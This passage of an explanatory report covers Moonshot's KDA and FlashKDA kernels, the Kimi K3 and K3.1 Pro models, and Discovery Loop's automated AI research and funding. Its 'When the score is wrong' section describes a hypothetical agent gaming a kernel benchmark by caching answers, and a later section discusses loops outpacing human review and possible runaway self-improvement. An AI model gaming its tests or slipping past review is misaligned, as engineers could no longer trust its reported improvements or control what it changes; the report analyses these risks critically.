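The main test used a model with 48 billion parameters, the size at which Moonshot later tested AttnRes. The researchers trained one version with KDA and one with only MLA, using the same recipe and 1.4 trillion tokens for each. They also compared these with a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA.

Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, the highest of the three, at about the same speed as full attention. The texts in that test were at most about 4,000 tokens long, so there was little cache to save. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it also scored highest, with 84.3 at 128,000 tokens. At that length it was 3.98 times as fast as full attention, according to the project page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear*. At a million tokens, the model took 1.84 milliseconds per generated token, 6.3 times faster than MLA.

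The abstract also claims up to 75% less cache, because three quarters of the attention layers no longer have a cache. Reading a quarter as much cache can make generation at most about four times as fast for the same group of requests. Most of the rest of the 6.3-fold speed-up probably comes from processing more requests at once, which the smaller cache leaves room for. That benefits a company with many users, but someone running a single request on an otherwise idle machine should expect a smaller speed-up.

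The quality results are harder to generalise. The abstract says that Kimi Linear beat MLA on every task by a sizeable margin, while the introduction says it "consistently matches or outperforms" full attention. The introduction's wording is safer, because in the main test Moonshot compared its own method with its own baseline at one model size. But Moonshot also chose KDA for its flagship, Kimi K3, which has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, close to the ratio in the 2025 report. The company would have had little reason to take that risk if its internal results at larger sizes had been poor.

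Small experiments help separate the effects of correction and forgetting. The researchers trained two-layer models to repeat random tokens backwards, to recall values stored under many keys, and to keep track of 64 separate stacks. KDA reached the highest accuracy on all three tasks at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and learned the first two much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which fades its memory but doesn't use the delta rule, failed all three. This suggests fading alone is not enough, though models this small are only a rough guide to large ones.

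KDA predates Chen's time at Moonshot, and he isn't among the 59 authors of *Kimi Linear*.

### FlashKDA

The KDA formula updates the table one token at a time. This suits text generation, but it wastes a GPU's ability to process the tokens of a long prompt in parallel. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot's kernels therefore divide a prompt into chunks and expand the formula across each chunk, so that the GPU can do most of the computation as matrix multiplications.

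The exact form of KDA reduces the computation this requires. A more general family of methods also fades each row separately but allows any two vectors in the correction term, whereas KDA uses the key for both. *Kimi Linear* reports that this cuts one group of matrix calculations from four to two and removes three further multiplications. Such kernels are still hard enough to write that organisers of a 2026 contest used the closely related gated delta rule to test coding agents. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team, won.

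In April 2026, Moonshot released FlashKDA, a faster set of KDA kernels. On Nvidia's H20, it reportedly processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the KDA code in flash-linear-attention, an open-source library, with the largest gain on batches of prompts of different lengths (Aesop Academy, 2026). Programs that already use the library can switch to FlashKDA without changing their code. In tests, FlashKDA's output has to match that of a plain reference program exactly, so the gain doesn't come from approximating the formula.

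Moonshot made the measurements itself, and the choice of chip affects them. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has high memory bandwidth but much less computing power than an H100. It reaches its full computing speed at only about 37 operations per byte of data moved from memory, compared with 295 for the H100. A kernel that is memory-bound on an H100 can therefore be compute-bound on an H20, and the speed-up could be quite different.

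The figures also cover only the KDA operation. If it accounted for 20% of the time needed to read a prompt, making it twice as fast would speed up the whole process by only about 11%. The rest of the time goes to full attention, the experts and communication between processors, which FlashKDA doesn't change.

One of Nathan Chen's first tasks at Moonshot was to speed up KDA kernels, which he worked on with Yu Zhang. *FlashKDA* (Yutian Chen, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, and neither Nathan Chen nor Zhang is one of them. Its first author, Yutian Chen, is a different person. Nathan Chen could have contributed code without becoming an author, but the author list is no evidence that he did.

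Chen's work may have gone into the older kernels instead. Moonshot had already published KDA code with the *Kimi Linear* report. 中国新闻周刊 says Songlin Yang, who had replied to Chen's DeltaNet post, founded the group behind flash-linear-attention. If Chen and Zhang improved the KDA code in that library, Moonshot measured FlashKDA against code that Chen had helped make faster.

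## What the techniques save in Kimi K3

Kimi K3 combines Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, which Moonshot had tested in 48-billion-parameter models. K3 is about 58 times as large. Moonshot claims that it uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. The claimed gain also includes the effects of many other changes, and more efficient training doesn't necessarily make a model cheaper to run or buy.

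### How the parts fit together

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes K3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models get access to earlier text, gives the order of the layers, taken from the configuration file that Moonshot released. K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. Every fourth layer uses full attention, and so does the last one.

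K3 has 186 layers in the sense used here, but Moonshot counts 93 because it treats each attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as one. In 92 of the feed-forward layers, a selector picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. The 896 experts work on compressed vectors with 3,584 entries instead of 7,168. SemiAnalysis suggests that this halving let Moonshot double the number of selected experts, from K2's eight to 16, without sending more data between processors.

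Block AttnRes links the layers across depth. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot grouped the 93 pairs of layers into seven blocks of 12 and a last block of nine. Each layer chooses among at most nine vectors, including the embedding and the partial sum. But a full block contains 24 layers, compared with six in the 48-billion-parameter test model, so K3's layers choose among much coarser groups.

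The table compares the two generations. Its figures come from arxiviq's *Kimi K3* and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which took them from the report and the released files.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 384 | 896 |
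| Selected experts per token | 8 | 16 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 2 |
| Longest text | 128K tokens | 1M tokens |

K3 does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token as K2. The claimed saving is relative to a K2-style model good enough to match K3, not to K2 itself.

In *Kimi K3*, Rots (2026) independently rebuilt the design from the report's description and counted 2.778 trillion parameters, 104.1 billion of them active. The description is evidently complete enough to reproduce the model's size. Rots couldn't check how efficiently the design learns, because that would require training large models and Moonshot hasn't released its training text.

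### The claim of 2.5-fold efficiency

The report's abstract attributes the gain to KDA, AttnRes, the new expert design and "refined training and data recipes" together. According to arxiviq, the number comes from scaling curves and applies to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The curves presumably plot loss against compute, like the ones Moonshot fitted for AttnRes.

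*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that took about $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and training K3 on the same amount of text would take $9.7 \times 10^{24}$. If the 2.5-fold figure is right, a K2-style model would need about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ to match K3. K3 is a much better model than K2, but Moonshot almost certainly used more compute to train it. K3 would have taken less only if Moonshot had trained it on fewer than 4.9 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely.

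The number is best treated as a rough estimate. Moonshot is unlikely to have trained a K2-style model at K3's full scale just for comparison, so it probably extrapolated from smaller models. The training data also changed, and if the new text resembles the test text more closely, the loss falls even if the model is no better at anything else.

Neither the abstract nor the launch post says how much of the 2.5 comes from AttnRes. The summaries by arxiviq and genaiassembling, which cover the report in some detail, also list the contributing changes without dividing the figure among them. Moonshot may have measured each change internally, but it has apparently not published a breakdown.

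### Why 1.25 doesn't divide out of 2.5

AttnRes had a compute advantage of about 1.25 in Moonshot's separate tests. A model with an advantage of $k$ needs $1/k$ of the baseline's compute to reach the same loss, so the savings are:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.25} = 20\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{1}{2.5} = 60\%$$

Dividing 2.5 by 1.25 gives the contribution of everything else in K3, a factor of 2, only if AttnRes saves the same fraction of compute whatever else changes in the model.

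Suppose the old recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss. AttnRes alone reduces this to 80, all the other changes without AttnRes reduce it to 44, and everything together reduces it to 40, a 2.5-fold saving. If Moonshot adds AttnRes first, AttnRes contributes a factor of 1.25 and the other changes a factor of 2.0. If it adds AttnRes last, AttnRes contributes a factor of 1.10 and the other changes 2.27. Both calculations are correct, so in this example AttnRes has no single share of the saving.

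Such overlap is quite possible in K3. AttnRes spreads the training signal more evenly across layers, and K3's new optimiser, which adjusts each attention head separately, might solve part of the same problem. The changes could also reinforce each other, and AttnRes would then help more in K3 than it did alone.

The tests behind the 1.25 figure also used much smaller models, with at most 528 million active parameters, about 1/200 as many as K3. Nobody has published the same comparison at K3's size.

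Sparser experts can also save compute. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025) cites K2's own tests, in which greater sparsity cut compute by a factor of 1.15 to 1.69 at equal loss. But K2 already used one expert in 48, and K3 uses one in 56, so this change alone probably saved little.

As a rough guess, AttnRes accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. Gains multiply, so they can be compared in doublings. AttnRes's factor of 1.25 is 0.32 of a doubling, and the total factor of 2.5 is 1.32 doublings. This assumes that the techniques' gains don't overlap and that AttnRes gives the same benefit at every size.

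### Cheaper to run

The 2.5-fold claim is only about training, where "cost-efficient" means that a model takes less compute to reach a given quality. The term can also mean that a model needs less hardware and time to run, or that its users pay less.

AttnRes slows the finished model by up to about 2%. It can still reduce running costs indirectly if it lets a smaller model reach the same loss. KDA saves much more when the model runs, by shrinking the cache.

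codepointer works out the size of this saving by comparing K3 with an otherwise identical model that has MLA, the compressed form of full attention, in all 93 attention layers. K3's cache grows by 27 KiB per token instead of 105 KiB. For a text of a million tokens, it takes up about 27 GiB instead of 105 GiB. Each request also needs about 222 MiB for KDA's fixed tables, so for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens K3 uses more memory than the all-MLA version would.

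The saving is smaller if the server keeps old prompts for reuse. According to SemiAnalysis, vLLM saves a copy of KDA's tables every 32K tokens and another at the end of each prompt. Each copy takes about 429 MiB because, according to codepointer, vLLM stores the main tables as four-byte numbers. The growing cache takes 864 MiB for 32K tokens, so the copies add about half as much again. The reduction compared with an all-MLA model then falls from 3.9-fold to about 2.6-fold.

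K3 still needs a lot of hardware. For efficient operation, Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends connected groups of at least 64 accelerators, the processors that run AI models. The model can run on fewer. SemiAnalysis fitted it on one server of Nvidia's B300 processors, but needed more than one server of the older B200.

The B300 server had room for about 3.25 million tokens of cache after loading the parameters. SemiAnalysis tested it with recordings of real coding agents, which repeatedly send long prompts. Throughput rose until the server was handling about eight requests at once. Beyond that, the cache overflowed, and the share of input that the server could reuse fell below 10%, compared with a theoretical 95%. Even with KDA, memory remains a bottleneck for this kind of work.

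### Prices

At launch, Moonshot charged $0.30 per million input tokens that were already in its cache, $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The cached price is important for agents because nearly all their tokens are input. In SemiAnalysis' recordings, the median turn had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, about the share Moonshot reports for coding, such a turn costs about 9 cents, compared with about 43 cents without the cache.

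Moonshot credits KDA and its caching system for the low price, but a price is weak evidence of cost. On 30 July, three days after Moonshot released the weights, SemiAnalysis found that no provider on the marketplace OpenRouter charged less than $3 for input and $15 for output. Providers with much lower costs would normally have had a reason to undercut Moonshot. But demand was unusually high, and Moonshot had paused new subscriptions because it was short of compute, so other providers may not have needed to compete on price.

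The price per token can also mislead, since one model may use far more tokens than another for the same job. Moonshot's report therefore gives costs per task. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web, K3 scored 91.2% at $2.03 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% at about twice the cost. On Moonshot's own coding test, K3 scored four points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. Moonshot chose these tests and ran K3 on them itself.

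### K3's standing at launch

Moonshot ranked K3 below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and outside test results were broadly consistent with that ranking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it fourth of 580 models. Fable 5 scored 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9. The next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51.1. K3 came first on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages without knowing which model made them.

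Its weakest results were on difficult science. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it scored 56.0% with tools, against 63.0% for Fable 5 and 58.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

K3 scored 42.0% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, and Fable 5 scored 35.0%. But Moonshot AI acknowledges in a footnote that Fable 5 triggered fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

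These rankings are poor evidence for AttnRes or KDA in particular, because K3 was also 2.7 times as large as K2 and had extensive reinforcement learning after pre-training. Both probably raised its scores.

### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, eight days after Chen announced his departure, and released the weights on 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained K3's existing parameters further. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

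*Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported that newer models from Z.ai and DeepSeek had moved up the leaderboards by then. K3.1 Pro put Moonshot back in front of them. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, wrote that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index and would almost certainly become the top open-weight model once its weights were released. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives its October position as fourth of 215 models, with 55 points. K3's 57.1 points in July probably came from an older version of the index, so the lower score doesn't mean the new model is worse.

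The new model is also a third cheaper than K3 was at launch, at $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, $2 for new input and $10 for output. But keeping input in the cache for an hour costs $4 per million tokens, so some users may save less than a third. A version that runs two to three times as fast costs twice as much for new input and output.

Artificial Analysis measured about 80.7 output tokens per second for the standard version, according to TrustList. For K3, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62.0. Better hardware or a lighter load on the servers could explain the difference. Introducing KDA or AttnRes cannot explain the higher speed or the lower price, because K3 already had both.

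### Whether Moonshot still relies on the techniques

K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In the other 24 attention layers, Moonshot replaced MLA with a form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. For each new token, those layers now read at most 2,048 earlier tokens, chosen by a learned selector, instead of the whole text. In August, SemiAnalysis had expected Moonshot to replace MLA in a future model such as K4, because processing long prompts with MLA takes a lot of compute.

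AttnRes almost certainly stays, though the *Notes* don't mention whether it does. K3's layers were trained to use weighted averages of earlier blocks, so going back to a plain sum would disrupt them, much as adding AttnRes to a finished model did in Luo and colleagues' test.

Moonshot kept both techniques in K3.1 Pro, but that is weak evidence that it would choose them again without Chen. It probably did most of the work on that model before he announced his departure, and removing either technique from a trained model would take considerable effort. The next model Moonshot trains from scratch will be a better test.

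Moonshot's plans for its older models suggest that it now depends on the techniques. TrustList reports that the company was closing the K2 series to new users on 31 October and would retire it by the end of December. K2's customers will then have to move to newer models. K2 has neither KDA nor AttnRes, but Moonshot's main newer models use both.

Moonshot may also need fewer people for the kernel work that was part of Chen's job. According to the launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development. In one of the report's examples, K3 cut the running time of an AttnRes kernel from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. Moonshot selected the example, and a faster kernel is easier to specify than a better model design. The example is therefore much weaker evidence that K3 could replace Chen's work on AttnRes itself.

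Other labs have not always adopted the two techniques together. The *Notes* list GLM-5.3-Flash as a model that combines KDA with mHC, DeepSeek's alternative to AttnRes.

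## Discovery Loop's automated research and its funding

Moonshot automated one part of its research when its developers used an early version of Kimi K3 to optimise kernels. Discovery Loop's founders want to automate the whole cycle of experiments, starting with the kind of machine-learning work Chen did in Beijing. They have raised $1.2 billion to do this, but so far the evidence that their system works consists mainly of their own figures.

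### The founders and the launch

Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Dean was leaving after 27 years and that the leadership of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was changing. Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026) says Dean led or contributed to MapReduce and Bigtable, which process and store data across thousands of computers, as well as the machine-learning software TensorFlow, Google's own AI chips and the Gemini models. Sanjay Ghemawat had worked closely with him for more than two decades. Quoc Le co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals was one of the leaders of Gemini.

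The four founders' experience suits the plan. Dean wrote in the launch thread, which Jacobs reproduced in *Radical Reads*, that automating experiments takes expertise in both machine learning and large computer systems. Le and Vinyals are best known for machine learning, Ghemawat for computer systems, and Dean for both. Google researchers used a similar idea about ten years ago in *neural architecture search*, in which a program tries many model designs and keeps the most accurate. According to Sina Tech's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), Dean said that people then had to write complicated code to define which designs the program could try. They can now describe the goal to a language model in ordinary words.

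Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor and will supply cloud computing (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). It will do so for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*. This spared the founders a long search for processors but makes them dependent on a former employer that does similar research. The reports don't give the size of Alphabet's stake or the price of the computing. If Discovery Loop pays the normal price, some of Alphabet's investment will return to Google as revenue.

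The founders made the company a public benefit corporation. Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company left room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. The legal form allows such decisions but does little to force them. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, directors of these corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, and generally only shareholders can sue over how directors balance them.

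### How an improvement loop works

Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* describes a cycle in which AI proposes an experiment, runs it, learns from the result and starts again. The company calls this an automated improvement loop but has not published a detailed example. A GPU kernel illustrates how such a loop can work. For example, a program that doubles a billion numbers and then adds 1 to each takes about 2.4 milliseconds on an H100 when it uses two separate kernels.

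An engineer gives an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code) the program and a test, and asks it to make the program faster without changing the output. The agent reads the code and proposes a change, such as merging the two kernels. It writes the new code as a separate version, so a mistake can't damage the current one. A scheduler then finds a free GPU and starts the test.

The test runs both versions on the same random numbers and compares the outputs. If they match, it times the new version a hundred times and takes the median, since any single run may be slow for unrelated reasons. The loop keeps the new version if it is correct and clearly faster than the best so far. Otherwise it discards the code but keeps the result, which the agent reads before making its next proposal. With invented timings, the first few rounds might look like this:

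| Round | Change | Correct output? | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Two separate kernels | Yes | 2.40 ms | |
| 1 | Merge the kernels | Yes | 1.31 ms | Keep |
| 2 | Split the list into smaller pieces | Yes | 1.38 ms | Discard |
| 3 | Read eight numbers at a time | Yes | 1.24 ms | Keep |
| 4 | Remove a check at the end of the list | No | 1.22 ms | Discard |

By round 3, the kernel can get only about 4% faster, because the program has to read 2 GB and write 2 GB, which takes an H100 at least 1.19 milliseconds. A larger gain would require changing the task or the chip, however long the agent ran.

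*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists four tools that the company built within days of its launch, each with a clear use in this cycle. A coding harness lets people and agents write the changes, a version control system tracks them, a cluster scheduler sets where and when the tests run, and a distributed file system can store the results. Existing products do all of these jobs, but building new tools may have been worth the effort because thousands of agents could easily create more versions and tests in a day than software made for human teams can handle.

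### Why kernels and model designs suit it

Most of the time saved comes from removing the wait between experiments. At Stanford University, in a public conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Dean gave the example of an experiment that ends at two in the morning. A researcher may not see the result until eight, while an automated system can read it and start the next experiment at once. If an experiment needs $c$ hours of computing, a person takes $h$ hours to respond and an agent takes $a$ hours, the loop speeds up a series of experiments by a factor of:

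$$\frac{c + h}{c + a}$$

A kernel test may take two minutes. If a person takes half an hour to respond to the result and an agent takes two minutes, the agent shortens each cycle from 32 minutes to four, making the loop eight times as fast. For an 18-hour training run whose result would otherwise wait six hours until morning, the speedup is at most 24/18, or about 1.3 times. Running many experiments in parallel increases the gain in both cases, but it takes more processors, and an experiment can't use results from others that are still running.

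Model designs take longer to test than kernels, but testing them is still quick by the standards of most sciences. The smallest models in Moonshot's scaling experiment had 194 million active parameters and trained on 38.7 billion tokens. Training each one took about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 32 hours for this, and eight would need about four. Each run produces a single number, the loss, which a program can compare with the baseline's without human judgment.

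Discovery Loop began with machine-learning research, machine-learning engineering and hardware design because, as Sina Tech reported, experiments in these fields can run entirely on a computer. Chen's experience at Moonshot would suit building automated research loops or judging their output, but this is only an inference because he hasn't disclosed his duties.

### When the score is wrong

A loop improves whatever its score measures, which may differ from what its designers want. For example, in the Attention Residuals experiments, Moonshot compared versions at 436 million active parameters, and the one with the lowest loss calculated a new query for every token. A loop scored only on loss would have selected that version. Moonshot's researchers rejected it because it added too much overhead, and they accepted a higher loss again when they chose Block AttnRes over the full version.

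The score could include memory and running time, but then someone has to decide how much slower a model may become in exchange for a 0.01 drop in loss. That depends on how many people will use the model and what hardware they have. A loop can search for the best design once it has such a rule, but it can't derive the rule from the experiments.

Agents can also find a gap in the test. Suppose the kernel test uses the same billion numbers for all hundred timed runs. An agent could write a program that calculates the answer once, stores it and returns it for the other 99. The output would be correct and the median time close to zero, but the program would be no faster on new data. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, since it only has to try changes and keep those that score well. An engineer could easily catch this case because the time falls below the 1.19-millisecond limit, but most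 scores have no known limit to check against.

Luck causes a similar problem even when the test is sound. If timings vary by 1% at random and a loop tries 1,000 useless changes, the best will appear about 3.2% faster. Given the spread that Jonathan Su found between repeated training runs, the best of 100 useless model designs would seem to lower the loss by roughly 0.0025 to 0.005.

The remedy is to retest the winning changes with new data and new random starting values before building on them. Retesting takes more computing, but it matters more as good ideas get rarer. If two of 100 proposals work and the test wrongly passes 5% of the rest, the loop will keep two good changes and about five bad ones after a single test.

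### Medicine and materials

The founders intend to expand beyond software. Dean's launch thread mentions the 14 Grand Challenges of the US National Academy of Engineering, and *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists better medicines and cheaper solar energy as later targets. In the Stanford conversation, Dean acknowledged that equipment, measurement and the materials themselves limit the speed of physical experiments.

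At four minutes per round, a loop can run 1,000 kernel tests in less than three days. If growing and measuring a batch of cells takes a week, 1,000 rounds take 19 years. A laboratory with room for 100 batches could finish 1,000 tests in ten weeks, but it would have only ten rounds of learning from earlier results. A faster agent would hardly help, because growing and measuring the cells takes almost all the time.

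Test scores are also less reliable in drug and materials research than in kernel optimisation. A kernel that is fast in a realistic test is usually fast in use, but a compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may not help a patient, or may harm healthy cells too, and a trial in patients takes years. A loop that optimised the result in the dish could therefore get better at finding compounds that pass that test but later fail. Similarly, a solar cell that performs well for a week in the laboratory may not last the decades required on a roof.

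Li also asked whether science done this way would rely too heavily on experiment. She noted that Newton and Einstein reached new theories largely by reasoning. Dean replied that an automated system could also propose theories to explain its data, then look for simpler ones that explain more. He suggested that a system with results from many fields might find connections that specialists miss. Later systems may be able to do this, but success with kernels would be little evidence that they can.

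### The figures of 2 December

In his post of 2 December, Dean said the company had 43 people, more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, and output per person at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere.

The number of staff is credible because Discovery Loop knows whom it employs, and a false figure would come out quickly. According to the post, the team also held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office.

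The number of loops is harder to interpret because the post doesn't define a loop. Dean had told the Stanford audience a few weeks earlier that about 20 were running. The December post came 119 days after the launch, so 5,000 loops is an average of 42 a day. If 20 had been running at a time throughout, each would have lasted about 11 hours, which is a reasonable length for a small project with many quick tests. But "loop" may have meant a continuing project in November and a single round of a project in December. In that case, 20 projects with 250 rounds each would make 5,000 loops.

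Either way, it is a count of attempts. The post doesn't give the number of attempts that produced a lasting improvement, the size of those improvements or what they cost. A loop that runs overnight on a kernel and finds nothing counts as much as one that discovers a better model design. A Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg (2026) repeats the number but attributes it to the company, so it isn't an independent source.

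The tenfold figure would be the most important of the three if it were well supported. Dean bases it on "various metrics" but doesn't name one. If those metrics include lines of code or experiments per person, agents can raise them greatly without improving the research. The baseline is also vague. The founders came from Google, where researchers share code with thousands of colleagues and spend time coordinating with them. A team of 43 carefully chosen people with new software and plenty of processors might well get more done per person even without automated loops.

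To separate these effects, the company could give the same engineers similar tasks, choose at random which ones they do with the loops, and count only changes still in use a month later. It could also publish a kernel or a model design for others to test. The post mentions early results, but Discovery Loop has shared them only with a small group of companies.

The claim looks even more ambitious next to Dean's long-term goal, which according to Sina Tech is to make experts in various fields 20 to 50 times as productive. If both figures use the same measure, a tenfold gain would put the company halfway to the lower end of that range after four months. More likely, they refer to different things. The December figure probably reflects the staff's sense that they are working much faster than before, rather than a measured gain.

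### Measured results at other companies

Other companies have published more specific evidence about automated research. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation. This supports the choice of kernels as a starting point, though Moonshot doesn't give the total time saved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers a wider range of work. In October, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, with the agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

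A loop can work well with an agent that usually fails, as long as the test is reliable. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%. The loop can easily discard the failures. If a person has to check each attempt, the same agent may take more time than it saves. Good automatic tests could therefore matter as much to Discovery Loop as good models.

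On 5 November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate covers a set of clearly measurable tasks and draws on interviews and some internal data. METR thought the use of AI in research was probably an important cause of the faster improvement, but found that AI could not yet do significant research on its own in the key parts of model training.

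METR's factor of 1.9 is compatible with Dean's factor of ten, because METR measured the progress of models and Dean was writing about the productivity of people. Researchers could write ten times as much code while their models improved only twice as fast, if most of the delay came from waiting for training runs. METR's figure is the better guide to how quickly Discovery Loop will produce better AI.

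### The $1.2 billion round

Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested. Dean names seven of the individuals, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. He says the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company accepted.

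Famous investors are a sign of trust in the founders more than of progress in the laboratory. Radical's partners saw the founders' slides only a few weeks before the launch, and the main investors committed before the company had an office. The individual investors may have joined later and known more, but the post doesn't give the size of their investments. Such a large seed round is also no longer unique. Stanciuc notes that LeCun's own start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March.

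Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation. The news site Business Insider reported in August that the company was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Targets $50 Bn Valuation in New Funding Round* (Negi, 2026), which also relied on Business Insider, reported that the target had risen to as much as $50 billion by September. If those valuations include the new money, $1.2 billion would buy 12% of the company at the lower valuation and 2.4% at the higher one. Both figures are targets from talks rather than prices investors have paid, and the higher one may belong to a later round that the founders haven't completed.

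Divided among 43 people, the round comes to about $27.9 million each. This is money for the company to spend, and much of it will probably go to computing. Rental prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and the provider, and Discovery Loop's terms with Google are private. At an assumed price of $3 per hour for an H100, the whole sum would buy:

$$\frac{\$1.2 \text{ billion}}{\$3 \text{ per hour}} = 400 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

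That would be enough to run about 45,700 GPUs for a year, or half as many at $6 per hour. In practice, the company also has to pay its staff, and it may use Google's own chips instead of Nvidia's.

The sum would pay for thousands of small experiments but is modest for developing the largest models. Each 48-billion-parameter model in Moonshot's AttnRes test took about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. At 40% of an H100's top speed, that is about 17,700 GPU-hours, or $53,000 at the assumed price, so 1,000 such runs would use less than 5% of the money. One successful training run for a model the size of K3, using the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for K2, would take about 6.8 million GPU-hours and cost around $20 million. Discovery Loop could afford several, but the larger AI companies also pay for failed attempts, reinforcement learning and the processors that serve their customers.

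Running the agents themselves should be affordable. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If all 43 people at Discovery Loop used that much for 250 working days, it would cost about $26 million a year. Even at ten times that rate, the seed money would last more than four years if it paid for nothing else.

### Concerns about AI that improves AI

Some people worry that automated AI research could run out of control. They argue that a system that improves AI research will help build a better system, which will then improve the research further. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), published the day after the launch, described a possible "intelligence explosion" that changes civilisation faster than people can understand or control it. It listed Discovery Loop's founding among the week's signs that leading researchers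 expected such a transition.

Li raised almost the opposite concern with Dean at Stanford. She said Silicon Valley used the term *recursive self-improvement* too loosely, and asked how much of the talk of endless acceleration had any technical basis. Her doubts deserve some extra weight because they ran against her interests. She is a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, and Dean's December post lists her among Discovery Loop's investors.

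Dean replied that self-improvement can happen without recursion. If an AI system tries many designs for a model that reads medical scans and keeps the best, the scan model improves, but the system that proposes the designs stays the same. For the process to be recursive, the system has to become better at research and use that ability to improve itself again. He thought that automation would speed this up but that unlimited acceleration was unrealistic, because computers still have to train the models, store the data and analyse the results.

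By that definition, Discovery Loop is at least trying to build a recursive system. Its agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure, and Dean writes that the company can use the results to improve its systems automatically. A better model for the agents would clearly count, but a faster kernel is a borderline case because it lets the agents run more experiments without improving their proposals.

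Dean is right that physical limits restrict how fast the improvement can go. The kernel example has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove, and training runs take time however quickly an agent reads the results. But people can lose control of a process long before its speed becomes infinite. If loops made changes ten times as fast as engineers could review them, the engineers would have to trust the automatic tests, including any that an agent had learned to exploit. In his reply to Li, Dean did not say who would check the improvement.

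On 30 November, BNN Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would impose a waiting period on AI self-improvement. In the post two days later, Dean didn't mention a similar rule, any limit on what the loops may change, or any requirement that a person approve the result. Discovery Loop may have such rules internally. The immediate danger is probably small because the company has 43 people and its loops mostly tune software, but it says it aims to make the loops much more capable.

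## The competition for young AI researchers

Discovery Loop hired a 17-year-old without a degree, even though it is a small company where each hire matters. Companies in both countries have been recruiting younger people, partly because they can now judge a researcher's work before any university has examined it.

### Why a company would hire without a degree

A degree is indirect evidence of ability. Machine learning candidates can often publish more direct evidence, such as a GPU kernel that anyone can download, check and time. Chen's post about DeltaNet led to his internship at Tilde Research, though Tilde also gave him a timed test. Such tests matter more now that an AI model can write a convincing blog post for someone who barely understands it.

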